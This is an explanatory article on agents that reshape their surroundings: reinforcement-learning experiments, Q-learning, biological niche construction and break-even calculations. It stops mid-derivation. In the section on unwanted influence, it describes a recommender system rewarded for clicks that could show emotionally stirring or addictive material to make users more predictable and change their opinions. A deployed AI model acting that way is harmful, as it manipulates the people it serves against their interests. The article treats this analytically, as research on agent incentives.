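# Agents that reshape their surroundings to make their own goals easier to achieve

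## What does it mean for an agent to reshape its surroundings?

An agent with a goal can adapt its behaviour to the world as it is, or it can change the world so that the goal takes less effort. In environment shaping, an agent makes a lasting change to its surroundings that affects how easily it reaches its goal. Biologists study a related process in living things, called niche construction. Computer programs that learn by trial and error can also shape their environments, at least in small simulated worlds.

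In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) had a learning program search for a goal cell in an unknown place on a 13-by-13 grid. The program could see only its own cell and the eight around it, each with a faint pattern of specks, and it earned a point only when it reached the goal. In one version of the grid, the program left a visible, slowly fading mark on every cell it crossed. Programs that could see their own trail earned more reward at nearly every memory size the researchers tested. With a trail, a program with 256 adjustable numbers for each possible move did at least as well as a larger program without one. The evidence for this advantage was weaker for a program with 400. The programs received no separate reward for leaving or following a trail.

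The trail served partly as memory. Martin and colleagues define an artifact as an observation that makes a different, earlier observation certain. For instance, a reader who finds a folded page corner can be sure that she once saw that page unfolded. They proved that if a record of past observations contains an artifact, at least one entry can be removed without losing information about what the agent will observe next, so an agent that can observe artifacts has less to store.

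### Agents, rewards and horizons

The grid experiment belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is the world outside the agent that it interacts with. A state describes how things are at one moment. An action is one of the agent's options, and a reward is a number that measures how good the action was in that state. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. On the grid, the state includes the agent's position and any marks still visible, the actions are steps in four directions, and the reward is 1 at the goal cell and 0 everywhere else.

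In RL, "goal" normally means collecting as much reward as possible over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes fits this form, though Murphy points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by those words. An agent can have a goal in this technical sense without wishing for or feeling anything.

Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The usual formula multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The total that the agent's training tries to maximise, called the return, is then:

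G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor therefore sets a horizon, which is how far ahead an agent or its training takes rewards into account. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 20 when γ is 0.95. Training can also impose a hard horizon by ending each attempt after a fixed number of steps.

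The horizon matters because changing the world usually lowers reward at first and raises it later. Suppose that an agent loses 5 units of reward now by clearing a path and saves 1 unit on every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the savings are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). They total 1 when γ is 0.5, which is less than the 5 units lost, and 9 when γ is 0.9. Clearing the path is worthwhile only if γ is above 5/6, or about 0.83.

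An action counts as environment shaping only if it makes a change that persists after the agent has moved on and that makes the goal easier or harder to reach. A change of state alone is not enough, because almost every action in RL changes the state, if only by moving the agent one cell. The fading trail is a borderline case because it is temporary. Some formal models rule out shaping. In a contextual bandit, which Murphy illustrates with online advertising, a program picks an advert to suit each web page. The model assumes that this choice has no effect on the situations the program meets next, though real adverts may still change the people who see them.

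### How Q-learning works

Q-learning, the method behind the fading-trail experiment, keeps a running estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return to expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step it corrects the estimate in the light of what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the new state, "max" selects the highest estimate among the actions available there, and η (eta) sets the size of the correction. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries one at random to learn about alternatives. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for leaving by the far end, a γ of 0.9 and an η of 1. When the agent first leaves by the far end, the estimate for that last step rises from 0 to 1. On the next run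 the estimate for the step before it rises to 0.9, and on the run after that the estimate for the first step rises to 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward in this way, without the agent needing a map of the corridor. In larger problems, a formula with adjustable weights replaces the table of estimates. The 256 numbers in the grid experiment were such weights.

The formula treats moving along a corridor and rearranging the corridor the same way. If dropping a marker leads to a state from which reward comes sooner, and the agent can see the marker, its estimated value for dropping markers can rise. Q-learning can therefore reinforce environment shaping even though nobody asked for it and the agent cannot predict what its markers will do.

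### By-product, habit and plan

A change to the surroundings can come about as a by-product, as a reinforced habit or as a plan.

A by-product is a change that an agent causes while doing something else and that does not affect its goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob knows the car will burn, but its loss does not help him, and he would set the fire even if the car were safe.

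A reinforced habit is an action that learning has strengthened because reward tended to follow it. The agent need not understand why the action works. Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004), in *Reactive Agents Learn to Add Epistemic Structures to the World*, modelled agents that could only react to what they sensed. These agents learned to systematically add structures to their world that reduced the mental work their task required. They did so both with Q-learning and with a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution by keeping and varying the more successful agents.

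An agent needs very little machinery to reshape its surroundings in a way that helps it. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes a task in which an agent shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. Between the two, it can't tell from its current observation which way to go. A two-position switch outside the agent solves the problem by storing a single bit of memory. Using only reflexes, the agent sets the switch at the unloading point, goes right for as long as the switch is set, and clears it at the loading point. The designers supplied the switch and the actions that flip it, so the agent only had to learn when to use them.

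To plan a change, an agent must predict that it will help and make it for that reason. Murphy separates learning, which works from samples of experience, from planning, which requires an explicit model of how the world behaves. An agent with a good model could build a bridge on its first day, before any bridge had brought it a reward. Learning and planning are harder to tell apart in practice. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) looks for implicit planning in agents trained without an explicit world model ("model-free" training), using a simulated foraging world with predators and food patches that run out. If such training can produce something like planning, knowing that an agent was trained this way is not enough to tell whether a given behaviour is a habit or a plan.

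The fading trail fits none of these descriptions neatly. The agent could not take a step without leaving a mark, so the trail began as a side effect of walking, but it still helped the agent. The agent learned to use the trail, but the experiment gives no evidence that it learned to produce one, and Martin and colleagues leave open whether agents can make such traces on purpose. Three claims are easily confused here: that a system changes its surroundings, that the change serves its objective, and that training selected the behaviour for that reason. The trail experiment supports the first two. It provides little evidence about the third, which would require a version in which leaving a mark was optional and preferably carried a penalty.

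### Tests that separate them

Three experimental manipulations help to tell the cases apart, because a by-product, a habit and a plan should respond to them differently.

| Manipulation | By-product | Reinforced habit | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action no longer leaves a change behind | Performance stays the same | Performance falls | Performance falls, unless the agent works out another way |
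| The change no longer brings a benefit | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues at first and fades with further training | Behaviour stops once the agent can tell that the benefit has gone |
| Rewards further ahead begin to count | No consistent effect | Behaviour appears after retraining, if the horizon now takes in the benefit | Behaviour can appear without retraining |

Removing the agent's ability to make the change is the simplest of these tests to carry out. Martin and colleagues did this by comparing the trail with a grid on which no path appeared. A fall in performance is good evidence that the change helps, but not that learning favoured the behaviour for that reason. It can also mislead about how the change helps. In further runs with fixed markings, a randomly drawn path and a set of geometric landmarks also reduced the memory that some agents needed. Part of the benefit apparently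 came from having something recognisable to navigate by, whether or not it led to the goal.

Removing the benefit of a change is a better way to test whether an agent chose the change for that benefit. An experimenter can make the change useless, or can provide the benefit whatever the agent does. Ward and colleagues base their definition of intention on the second method: an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had the outcome been guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He would still burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

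The same test works on software. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally sits at the far right of the level, and agents trained on that layout run right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it carried on to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did change course.

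This test is better at ruling out by-products than at distinguishing habits from plans. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts when circumstances change. A reflex such as "if there is no marker here, drop one" would pass, since it stops as soon as someone else supplies the marker. To separate planning from habit, a tester has to remove the benefit in a way that the agent never met in training but has enough information to work out. A planner could then stop at once, while a habit would last until repeated lack of reward weakened it, and might last indefinitely in a program that has stopped learning.

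In the path-clearing example, an agent that learns well should start to clear paths when γ rises above 5/6. A threshold there in the horizon test would be strong evidence that the later benefit drives the behaviour. But a longer horizon can also change everything else the agent does. For example, the agent may travel further and so leave more marks of every kind. The test should therefore include a second environment for comparison, in which the horizon lengthens by the same amount but altering the surroundings brings no benefit.

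### Two separate questions

One question about environment shaping is how general it is among learning systems. Another is when it becomes unwanted influence over people or institutions.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines one way a task can encourage an agent to reshape its surroundings. The agent has an instrumental control incentive when it gains by influencing a variable because that variable affects its reward. On a diagram of causes and effects, such an incentive is possible only if a chain of influence runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the reward. Side effects outside any such chain do not count, even if every optimal policy produces them. The incentive shows that influence would benefit the agent, but whether a particular system learns to exert that influence depends on its training and must be tested by experiment.

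Answering the question of generality would not settle when shaping is unwanted. People who cross rough ground by the same line gradually clear a path, which makes each later crossing easier. Kirsh's *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* uses path-making as an example of a creature fitting the terrain to its body. Everitt and colleagues discuss recommender systems, the software that chooses what each person sees online, and observe that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on. A system rewarded for clicks could therefore do better by showing posts that stir strong emotions, and so change the user's opinions.

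In RL terms, the two cases look alike. Each involves a lasting change that makes later success easier, and learning could reinforce either one. But the customer, unlike the rocks, has interests, and she might well object to a company changing her opinions to make her clicks more predictable. This difference doesn't provide a rule for which changes are acceptable, since a path can run through a neighbour's crops and people often welcome a teacher's influence. Any criterion for unwanted influence has to draw on facts about the people affected, such as what they would agree to, and the agent's reward may not reflect those facts at all.

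In an example from Ward and colleagues, a viewer prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. A recommender knows her preference and earns 1 point if she watches what it shows her and 0 if she does not. She will watch anything that matches her taste, and also anything addictive. A policy of matching her taste therefore scores 1 every time, and so does a policy of showing her addictive material. Both policies are optimal, so training on this score does not favor the helpful one.

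An agent can also cause unwanted effects that it has no incentive to cause. Bob lit a fire for the insurance money, and it destroyed Alice's car. Her loss was the same even though he gained nothing from it. A recommender could likewise make its users angrier as a by-product of some other pattern in what it shows them. The users would still be angrier even though the tests for habit and plan would correctly show that training had not selected for the anger.

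## What does biology say about organisms that change their own environments?

Niche construction is the process by which organisms modify their own or each other's environments, and so change the natural selection that acts on them. Beavers, for example, build dams that suit their own needs. Some desert snails eat lichens that grow inside rocks, producing tonnes of soil on which other species depend. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) counts both as niche construction, although the soil is only a by-product of the snails' feeding.

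### Two ways to fit an environment

Darwin wrote about how earthworms alter soil, and biologists have never disputed that organisms change their environments. In 1983 the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin used two pairs of equations to argue that evolutionary theory gave these changes too small a role. John Odling-Smee of Oxford coined the term "niche construction" in 1988. He, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman later popularized the idea in their book *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution* (2003).

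Lewontin's first pair of equations represents the standard view:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

O stands for the organisms, E for their environment, and d/dt for the rate at which each changes. How the organisms evolve depends on what they are like now and on their environment. The environment changes by itself, as a climate might. In Lewontin's alternative, only the second line is different:

dE/dt = g(O, E)

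In Lewontin's second pair of equations, the environment's changes also depend on the organisms, so each side keeps altering the conditions for the other. *What's new about niche construction theory?*, a web page that defends the theory, acknowledges that the first pair can mislead. Lewontin knew that biologists recognised the effects of organisms on their surroundings. He was criticising the habit of studying ecology and evolution separately, as if those effects were too small or brief to matter.

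An invented example shows what the extra term does. Suppose some worms do best in soil with a moisture level of 10, but their soil is at 2. Evolution moves the worms' ideal level towards the soil's actual level at a speed proportional to the gap. If the worms never alter the soil, their ideal falls all the way to 2. If their digging also moves the soil towards their ideal, three times as fast as they evolve, the two levels meet at 8. The worms then fit their soil well, and three-quarters of the change has taken place in the soil.

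Earthworms change their own environment. They have lived on land for millions of years but have kept the physiology of their freshwater ancestors. They process the soil in ways that help them draw water into their bodies.

### Kinds of niche construction

An organism can change the conditions it lives in by physically altering a place, which biologists call perturbation, or by moving, which they call relocation. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (Svensson, 2017) describes how *Anolis* lizards relocate to warm spots when it is cold, which partly removes the pressure to evolve a body that copes better with cold. Relocation alone isn't environment shaping, because it leaves the environment itself unchanged.

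Niche construction is inceptive if it introduces a new change and counteractive if it cancels out a change that something else has caused. Improvements in the paper from which some wasps build their nests were inceptive, and according to *Niche construction in ecology*, they apparently had massive effects on where the wasps live, how large their colonies grow and how complex their societies are. Wasps also counteract changes in nest temperature by carrying droplets of water to a hot nest to cool it, and by stretching and contracting their abdomens together to warm a cold one. This counteractive behaviour is a form of stabilisation, which means shaping an environment in a way that makes it more predictable or slower to change.

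Some changes outlast the organisms that made them and affect later individuals, which biologists call ecological inheritance. Beaver families can maintain a dam for decades, so a young beaver may inherit a lake as well as its parents' genes. In mathematical models, evolution can lag behind a change in behaviour because the altered resource takes generations to build up or run down. A habit that reduces an organism's own survival or reproduction can also spread in these models because it benefits distant descendants.

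Laland and his co-authors give three criteria for deciding whether niche construction has affected evolution:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences the selection pressures on some organism, which may be the one that made it.
3. At least one affected population evolves in response.

Niche construction occurs when organisms change their environment in a way that alters natural selection on themselves or other species. Showing that it had evolutionary consequences also requires evidence that a population evolved in response. Dairy farming put milk into the adult diet, which made it useful for adults to digest lactose, and gene variants for doing so spread. For many nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown an evolutionary response. Field comparisons can help, such as those in Lake Tanganyika, where the activity of a shell-dwelling fish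 leaves shells clumped in some parts of a shell bed and evenly spread in others. *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History* uses this contrast to study how the arrangement of shells affects the fish.

None of the criteria requires that the change help the organism that made it, or that natural selection favoured the behaviour because of the change. In a 2006 model by Silver and Di Paolo, organisms mate and settle close to home, so those that alter a place also tend to carry genes that do well in the altered place. The altering habit can then spread through the whole population because those other genes succeed. Biologists say there is selection *of* the habit but no selection *for* it. Someone who saw only that every member of the population had the habit, and that the altered environment affected its evolution, could easily mistake the habit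 for an adaptation.

### Is selection gentler in a regulated environment?

If a nest keeps eggs and chicks warm, a chick's ability to withstand cold matters less to its survival. Selection on that ability should therefore be weaker and vary less between mild and harsh years. *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (Clark, Deffner and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction on published measurements from wild populations. The study used selection gradients, which measure how steeply survival or reproductive success rises or falls with a trait such as leg length, after allowing for related traits. It used 1,045 gradients to compare years, 257 to compare places, and a pooled set of 1,230 to compare the strength of selection.

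Two researchers sorted the gradients by the source of the selection, without seeing the gradients' values. Some sources were parts of the environment that organisms had built or chosen and kept within bounds, such as a burrow. Others were independent of organisms or only weakly affected by them, and many were a mixture of the two.

Selection varied much less from year to year when organisms had at least partly constructed its source. The 99% credible intervals, the ranges that very probably contain the true values, did not overlap. The result held for physical structures and for choices of habitat or food, whether the species under study or another species had constructed the source. Selection from constructed sources seemed to vary slightly less between locations too, but the evidence was weak, and the pattern reversed among the few studies that had measured both constructed and other sources.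 Constructed sources also produced somewhat weaker selection on average, though the estimates partly overlapped.

Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional. Only 48 of the 1,045 gradients used to compare years came from purely constructed sources, and those 48 came from three studies. A source counted as constructed only if organisms regulated it in a consistent way, so some of the steadiness may result from that definition. The researchers found just eight gradients for novel changes, too few to analyse, and under the theory, some of these changes should make selection stronger. The study therefore supports a claim about organisms that regulate their surroundings, but not about all organisms that change them.

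### When organisms make their surroundings worse

Lewontin's equations allow organisms to make their environment worse for themselves as well as better. If the imaginary worms' digging dried the soil faster than the worms could evolve to tolerate dryness, they would become less suited to their soil over time.

Parasites that share a host sometimes compete to extract as much from it as they can, and so kill it sooner. Yam farmers in some West African populations also made their surroundings more dangerous, by clearing land in a way that left more standing water after rain, where malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. The extra malaria then favoured the gene variant behind sickle cell anaemia, because the variant gives some protection against malaria. The farming meets all three criteria even though it increased malaria.

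An organism that works to improve a place may do worse than competitors that benefit from the improvement without doing the work. In a 2009 model by Krakauer, Page and Erwin, this kind of competition tends to eliminate niche construction.

An organism can also benefit from making its environment worse. Some pines spread needles that make fire more likely, and the fire kills competitors that are less resistant to it. *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) calls this negative niche construction and allows for it in an evolutionary simulation.

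### A simulated population

Their simulated world is a row of niches running from south to north. The state of each niche is a single number, which determines how many agents it can hold and which agents do well there. Part of the state is fixed and is slightly higher in each niche further north. The agents construct the rest:

constructed part now = ½ × constructed part one generation ago + total contribution of the agents that reproduce there

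Half of any change therefore fades in each generation, and the next generation inherits the remainder.

Each agent has four genes, which encode the state it prefers, how wide a range of states it tolerates, how fast its genes mutate, and how much it raises or lowers the state of a niche in which it reproduces. An agent with a wide tolerance can live in more niches but does less well in its favourite one. The simulation doesn't directly reward or penalize agents for changing a niche.

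Nisioti and Moulin-Frier first varied the number of niches, running ten populations in each condition with all agents competing across the whole world. With one niche, all ten populations died out, half after raising the state and half after lowering it. Four died out with 20 niches, three with 50 and two with 100. In a single niche, all the agents' changes accumulated in the same place, and the state swung too widely for the population to keep up. With many niches, a population could leave one and let its changes there fade. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier conclude that populations go extinct only when there is a single niche, but in their own runs extra niches only made extinction less likely.

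They then kept the number of niches at 100 and compared two rules for who reproduces. Under global selection, agents compete on their average fitness across all the niches they can survive in. These populations evolved a wider tolerance and crowded into a narrow band of niches. In nine of the ten runs, the band moved to one end of the world. The movement started when the agents' combined construction happened to push the state slightly up or down. Agents that preferred the new state did best and could also live in the next niche along, where they pushed the state the same way again. In another run, the population lowered the state of its niches until they were uninhabitable, moved next door, and came back once the damage had faded. It repeated this cycle many times before dying out.

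Under local selection, where agents compete separately within each niche, populations evolved high mutation rates instead of wider tolerance. Agents in the same niche altered it by similar amounts, with about a hundredth of the variance seen under global selection. They mostly raised the state in the north and lowered it in the south, which made both the environment and the population's genes more diverse.

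A wasp cools a hot nest and warms a cold one, but a simulated agent's gene fixes its contribution whatever state the niche is in. Because no single agent can regulate the niche, the extinctions are weak evidence about organisms that can. All the runs also used the same rate of fading, and slower fading would leave more of each change for later generations to deal with.

### Process or effect?

Niche construction theory opposes a view that Laland and Sterelny (2006) illustrate with a 1992 quotation from the evolutionary biologist George Williams: "Adaptation is always asymmetrical; organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa." Richard Dawkins had already described the beaver's dam as an "extended phenotype", an adaptation outside the animal's body. In his view, dams evolve like any other adaptation, because genes that lead to better dams leave more copies of themselves. Dawkins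 later objected that the term "niche construction" lumps such adaptations together with mere by-products, and he called the temptation to use it for by-products "little short of pernicious".

Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) set out the dispute jointly in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, with Laland as the advocate and his four co-authors as sceptics. They agree that standard evolutionary theory can be used to study niche construction and could, in principle, make every prediction that the newer theory makes. They disagree about whether niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right.

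The sceptics define an evolutionary process as something that changes how common genes are, and they count four: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. Dairy farming changed which genes were useful, and natural selection then made those genes more common. A change of climate can also alter which genes are useful, and nobody counts climate as an evolutionary process. The sceptics also point out that natural selection filters out harmful genes, because they leave fewer copies. Niche construction covers every change that organisms make to their environments, good or bad, and the sceptics see nothing in it that would retain the good ones.

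The advocate's best example is also dairy farming. There are no genes for keeping cows, so earlier selection can't fully explain why some populations took it up and others did not. In those that did, a learned practice set the direction of later genetic evolution. Unlike a change in climate, this change also depended on what the population did in each generation. Dams raise a further difficulty for Dawkins's account, which follows the feedback from a dam to the genes for building it. The lake behind the dam also alters selection on other beaver traits, including social behaviour and vulnerability to disease, for as long as the lake lasts.

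Laland argues that organisms that acted on their surroundings at random could not stay alive. If a habit did more harm than good on average, selection or learning would filter it out. He limits this claim to the short term, because effects that help now can build up and do harm later. The sceptics reply that standard theory already explains why animals learn useful habits, and that his argument doesn't cover effects on other species.

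Part of this dispute is about the word "process", and most biologists probably agree with the sceptics on that. Uller and Helantera (2017) note that niche construction has not entered the textbooks on evolution. Svensson argues that biologists have long studied feedback between organisms and environments under other names, and that they need more measurement, using tools they already have. The disagreement about the filter matters more for how general environment shaping is. Laland's own account is that changes tend to help the organism that makes them because selection or learning has weeded out harmful habits. Neither has acted on a new by-product or on a harm that takes generations to appear.

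### What carries over to a single lifetime

Much of the vocabulary of niche construction also applies to individuals. *How Individualized Niches Arise* describes how an animal can improve its match with its surroundings by altering them, choosing different ones, or adjusting itself. An animal can do all three within its lifetime. A program that learns by trial and error has the same options, and its actions can also be inceptive or counteractive. Lewontin's second pair of equations describes such a program if O stands for its policy and E for the world it acts on. Reward then selects among behaviors, as survival and reproduction select among traits in evolution.

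The evolutionary findings are harder to apply to a lone learner. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* uses "selective niche" only for whatever determines the relative fitness of competing types in a population. A lone learner has no competing types, so its training has no direct counterpart to the selection gradients that Clark and colleagues analysed, or to a habit spreading because neighbouring genes succeed.

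Ecological inheritance requires a successor, so nothing is passed on if an experimenter resets the world after every attempt. But a new version of a program can inherit changes if developers train it on a world that the old version altered, for example when a social-media feed has altered its users. Evolution can also favour a sacrifice that benefits distant descendants, while a single learner has no reason to make one for a benefit beyond its time horizon.

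However, a learner can change course much faster than the simulated populations could. The simulated agents kept changing their niche in the direction their genes set, and only later generations could change it in another direction. A program that is still learning can stop damaging its surroundings within its own lifetime, but only if the damage lowers its reward soon enough for it to learn the connection.

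## When is changing the world cheaper than adapting to it?

Whether an agent should spend effort removing an obstacle or getting better at dealing with it depends on how often the obstacle would otherwise come up again and how long it stays away once removed.

### Tasks as graphs

Kirsh describes how a change affects a task by representing the task as a directed graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a state in which the agent must choose what to do. Each arrow is an action that leads to another state and takes time or energy or carries risk. The agent completes the task by following arrows until it reaches a state that counts as success. A bird building a nest, for instance, starts with a chosen branch and whatever sticks, feathers and paper lie nearby. It chooses an item to fetch, and once the item is in its beak, it chooses where to put it or drops it.

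Some changes alter the graph of states and actions. They can make bad states rarer. A squirrel that stores nuts in autumn, for example, seldom faces a winter day with no food within reach. Changes can also add actions. New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs, which let them search holes they could not search otherwise. Changes can also alter the consequences of actions the agent already has. After someone clears a path over rocky ground, each step takes less effort.

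Kirsh counts two further strategies as altering the graph, though neither is environment shaping because the physical world stays the same. A beaver can skip a stream that looks too hard to dam, which removes a difficult starting point from its task. A lion can climb a hill to see how a herd is arranged before attacking. In Kirsh's example, the lion's expected payoff is 4.5 if it attacks at once and 5 if it looks first, so the climb is worthwhile if the effort subtracts less than 0.5 from the payoff.

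Other changes leave the graph intact but reduce the mental work of finding a path through it. In the game of 15, two players take turns picking cards numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. If the players lay the cards out in a magic square, where every line adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses. The possible moves are the same, but the players can see a winning line without doing arithmetic. Kirsh calls an environment more "cognitively congenial" when it makes fewer mental demands.

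Kirsh reports that people who counted 30 mixed coins without touching or pointing at them got the wrong answer more than half the time. Pointing reduced the error rate to about 35%, and moving the coins reduced it to about 20%. In a pilot study, people had to find the longest of 20 scattered sticks. Those who could not touch, point at or rearrange the sticks took over 55% more time and made more than three times as many errors as those who could. People who were free to move the sticks put the rejects in a pile, so they didn't have to remember which ones they had checked. The pile stored that information for them, much as the fading trail did for the program on the grid. Kirsh expected this kind of redesign mainly in humans, but Chandrasekharan and Stewart later built purely reactive agents that learned a simple version of it.

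A change that helps with one task can leave an agent worse off overall. Chimpanzees leave good nut-cracking stones where they often crack nuts, which saves them a search next time, but Kirsh warns that the stones might also attract predators. In his account, a redesign benefits a creature only if the gain on one task outweighs any losses on its others.

A learning program may have no such total to check against. If its reward covers only nut-cracking, a rise in predators will not deter it unless they interrupt the cracking. Kirsh's total includes only the creature's own tasks, so it leaves out effects on others, such as the neighbours a beaver floods.

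### Agents that keep their surroundings in order

Research on machine learning has usually assumed that an agent finds regularities in the world and exploits them. *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (Hammond and Converse, 1991) proposed that an agent that stays in one environment for a long time can also create and maintain regularities. *Learning and Enforcement* (Hammond, 1990) had already argued that much of what looks like natural order is artificial, because people arrange the world to make learning and planning easier.

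*The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995) describes six types of stability that people rely on and enforce. *Simplifying the environment* (Sotala, 2016) quotes these descriptions in arguing that simpler surroundings take less computation to navigate.

| What stays stable | Example | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Glasses go back to the same place after every wash | Searching |
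| Schedule | Dinner is at the same time every day | Planning around an unknown hour |
| Resource availability | Someone buys more coffee before it runs out | Checking whether a plan can go ahead |
| Satisfaction | People collect their post on the way into their building | Making a separate trip for each goal |
| Plan use | A traveller always flies to and from conferences as late as possible | Studying each conference's programme |
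| Cues | A paper left on the desk is in view the next morning | Remembering to read it |

Only some of these examples shape the environment. The glasses, the coffee and the paper are physical things the agent has put where they will be useful. The traveller's routine makes only the traveller's own behaviour more regular and doesn't change the airline's timetable. A fixed dinner time is in between, because other members of the household come to plan around it.

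Hammond, Converse and Grass demonstrated the approach with a program called FixPoint, which performed better over time as it stabilised its environment. They designed it to do this, so FixPoint is evidence that the strategy can be worthwhile, but it does not show that a learner would find the strategy unaided.

An agent can also be much simpler if its environment is orderly. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill describe Toast, a program that plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. At each moment, Toast picks a food that is already cooking and looks up the next step in a table. If the step needs a tool, it takes a clean one, or cleans a dirty one if none are clean. It stores no plans or model of the kitchen, because it can tell from a beaten egg that the next step is to cook it. In one run, Toast made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of buttered toast, set the table and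 then cleaned up. Toast can be this simple because Agre and Horswill designed the kitchen so that any whisk can replace any other and a dirty tool can always be cleaned.

They also point out that much maintenance goes on whether or not anyone currently needs it. Hospital staff would still disinfect the bathrooms if there were no patients for a while. A driver who keeps a working torch in the car doesn't have to plan for a breakdown in the dark before every trip. Kirsh gives an economic reason for working ahead. An agent with nothing urgent to do can easily spare time now but may need it badly later, so it should do more maintenance now if it is unsure when it will next have a spare moment.

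### A break-even calculation

The path-clearing example allowed for discounting, but it assumed that the path stayed clear and that the agent used it at every step. A fuller formula drops those assumptions. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that a change costs k and saves s each time the agent uses it, starting immediately. The agent discounts later savings by a factor g from one use to the next. The change also wears off, so only a fraction r of its benefit survives from each use to the next. Over n uses, the change pays if:

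k < s × [1 + gr + (gr)² + … + (gr)ⁿ⁻¹]

If s = 2, g = 0.95 and r = 0.9, then gr = 0.855. The first three uses save 2, 1.71 and about 1.46, or about 5.2 in total. With unlimited uses, the total approaches 2/(1 − 0.855), or about 13.8. A change that takes 10 of the same units to make is therefore not worthwhile for an agent that will use it only three times, since it breaks even at the ninth use.

The horizon affects this calculation in two ways. A hard limit on the length of an attempt reduces n, and a low discount factor reduces g. With g at 0.5, even unlimited uses are worth only about 3.6, so the agent should change the world only if doing so takes very little effort. The same reasoning applies to a recommender that could make its users easier to please but would benefit only after several visits.

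Persistence (r) has the same effect as patience (g), since the two appear only as a product. Unlimited uses are worth about 3.8 if r falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and about 33.6 if it rises to 0.99. At the lower value, an agent with a long horizon has little more reason to make the change than a short-sighted one.

How often the agent uses the change matters because the benefit fades between uses. Suppose that g and r apply to each day and the agent uses the change only every fifth day. Each use is then worth 0.855⁵, or about 0.46, times as much as the one before, and unlimited uses total about 3.7. The change was worth making for daily use, but with use every fifth day it never returns the 10 required to make it.

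Maintaining the change can also be worthwhile. Suppose the agent could spend 1 at each use to keep the change in perfect condition. It would save only 1 each time instead of 2, but the saving would not shrink, so unlimited uses would be worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, compared with 13.8 if the agent let the change decay. If the agent had to spend 15 to make the change, doing so would be worthwhile only if it also maintained the change.

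The saving s depends on what the agent would do otherwise. If it could easily learn to cope with the obstacle, removing the obstacle would save little. Learning a skill also has an advantage over clearing a path, because the agent can use the skill in other places. However, skills can interfere with each other. Kirsh notes that a body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks, so a fast runner may do better to clear the rocks than to become a climber.

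The formula shows when changing the world is worthwhile, but an agent may not know this. A program that learns by trial and error incurs the cost k before it experiences any of the savings, and experiments with learning agents are needed to find out whether it continues long enough to reach them.

### A world that flips between two states

In the calculation above, the agent changes its surroundings once and the change decays at a given rate. An agent might instead slow the world's own changes. Lee, Flack and Krakauer modelled such an agent in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2023) and revised their analysis in *Constructing stability* (2024).

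The world in the model has two states. For example, food might turn up more often on the left or on the right. A number h_E gives the direction and strength of this bias, and the chance of finding food on the right is ½ + ½ tanh(h_E). This chance is about 60% when h_E is 0.2 and about 40% when h_E is −0.2. At each step, the bias switches sides with probability 1/T, so it lasts T steps on average.

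The agent takes a noisy reading of the bias at each step and blends it with its previous estimate, h:

new h = (1 − β) × reading + β × old h

The weight β sets how long the agent's memory lasts. Old readings fade over about −1/ln β steps, which is 9.5 steps when β is 0.9 and 1.4 steps when β is 0.5. A long memory averages out noise in the readings, but after the world flips, the agent keeps acting on outdated information until the old readings fade.

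Lee and colleagues measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the agent's probabilities with the true ones and is zero when they match. If the true split is 60–40, an agent that assumes 50–50 has a misfit of about 0.03 bits, while one that assumes 40–60 has a misfit of about 0.12 bits, four times as much. An agent with a good memory therefore has a large misfit after every flip.

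The best memory balances these two effects. Call its length m. The agent spends a fraction m/T of its time recovering from flips, and in the model the cost during recovery is itself proportional to m, so the total cost of recovery grows as m²/T. For the rest of the time, a longer memory improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns: the gain grows as the logarithm of m. One more step of memory therefore adds a cost proportional to m/T and a gain proportional to 1/m. These are equal when m² is proportional to T, which gives:

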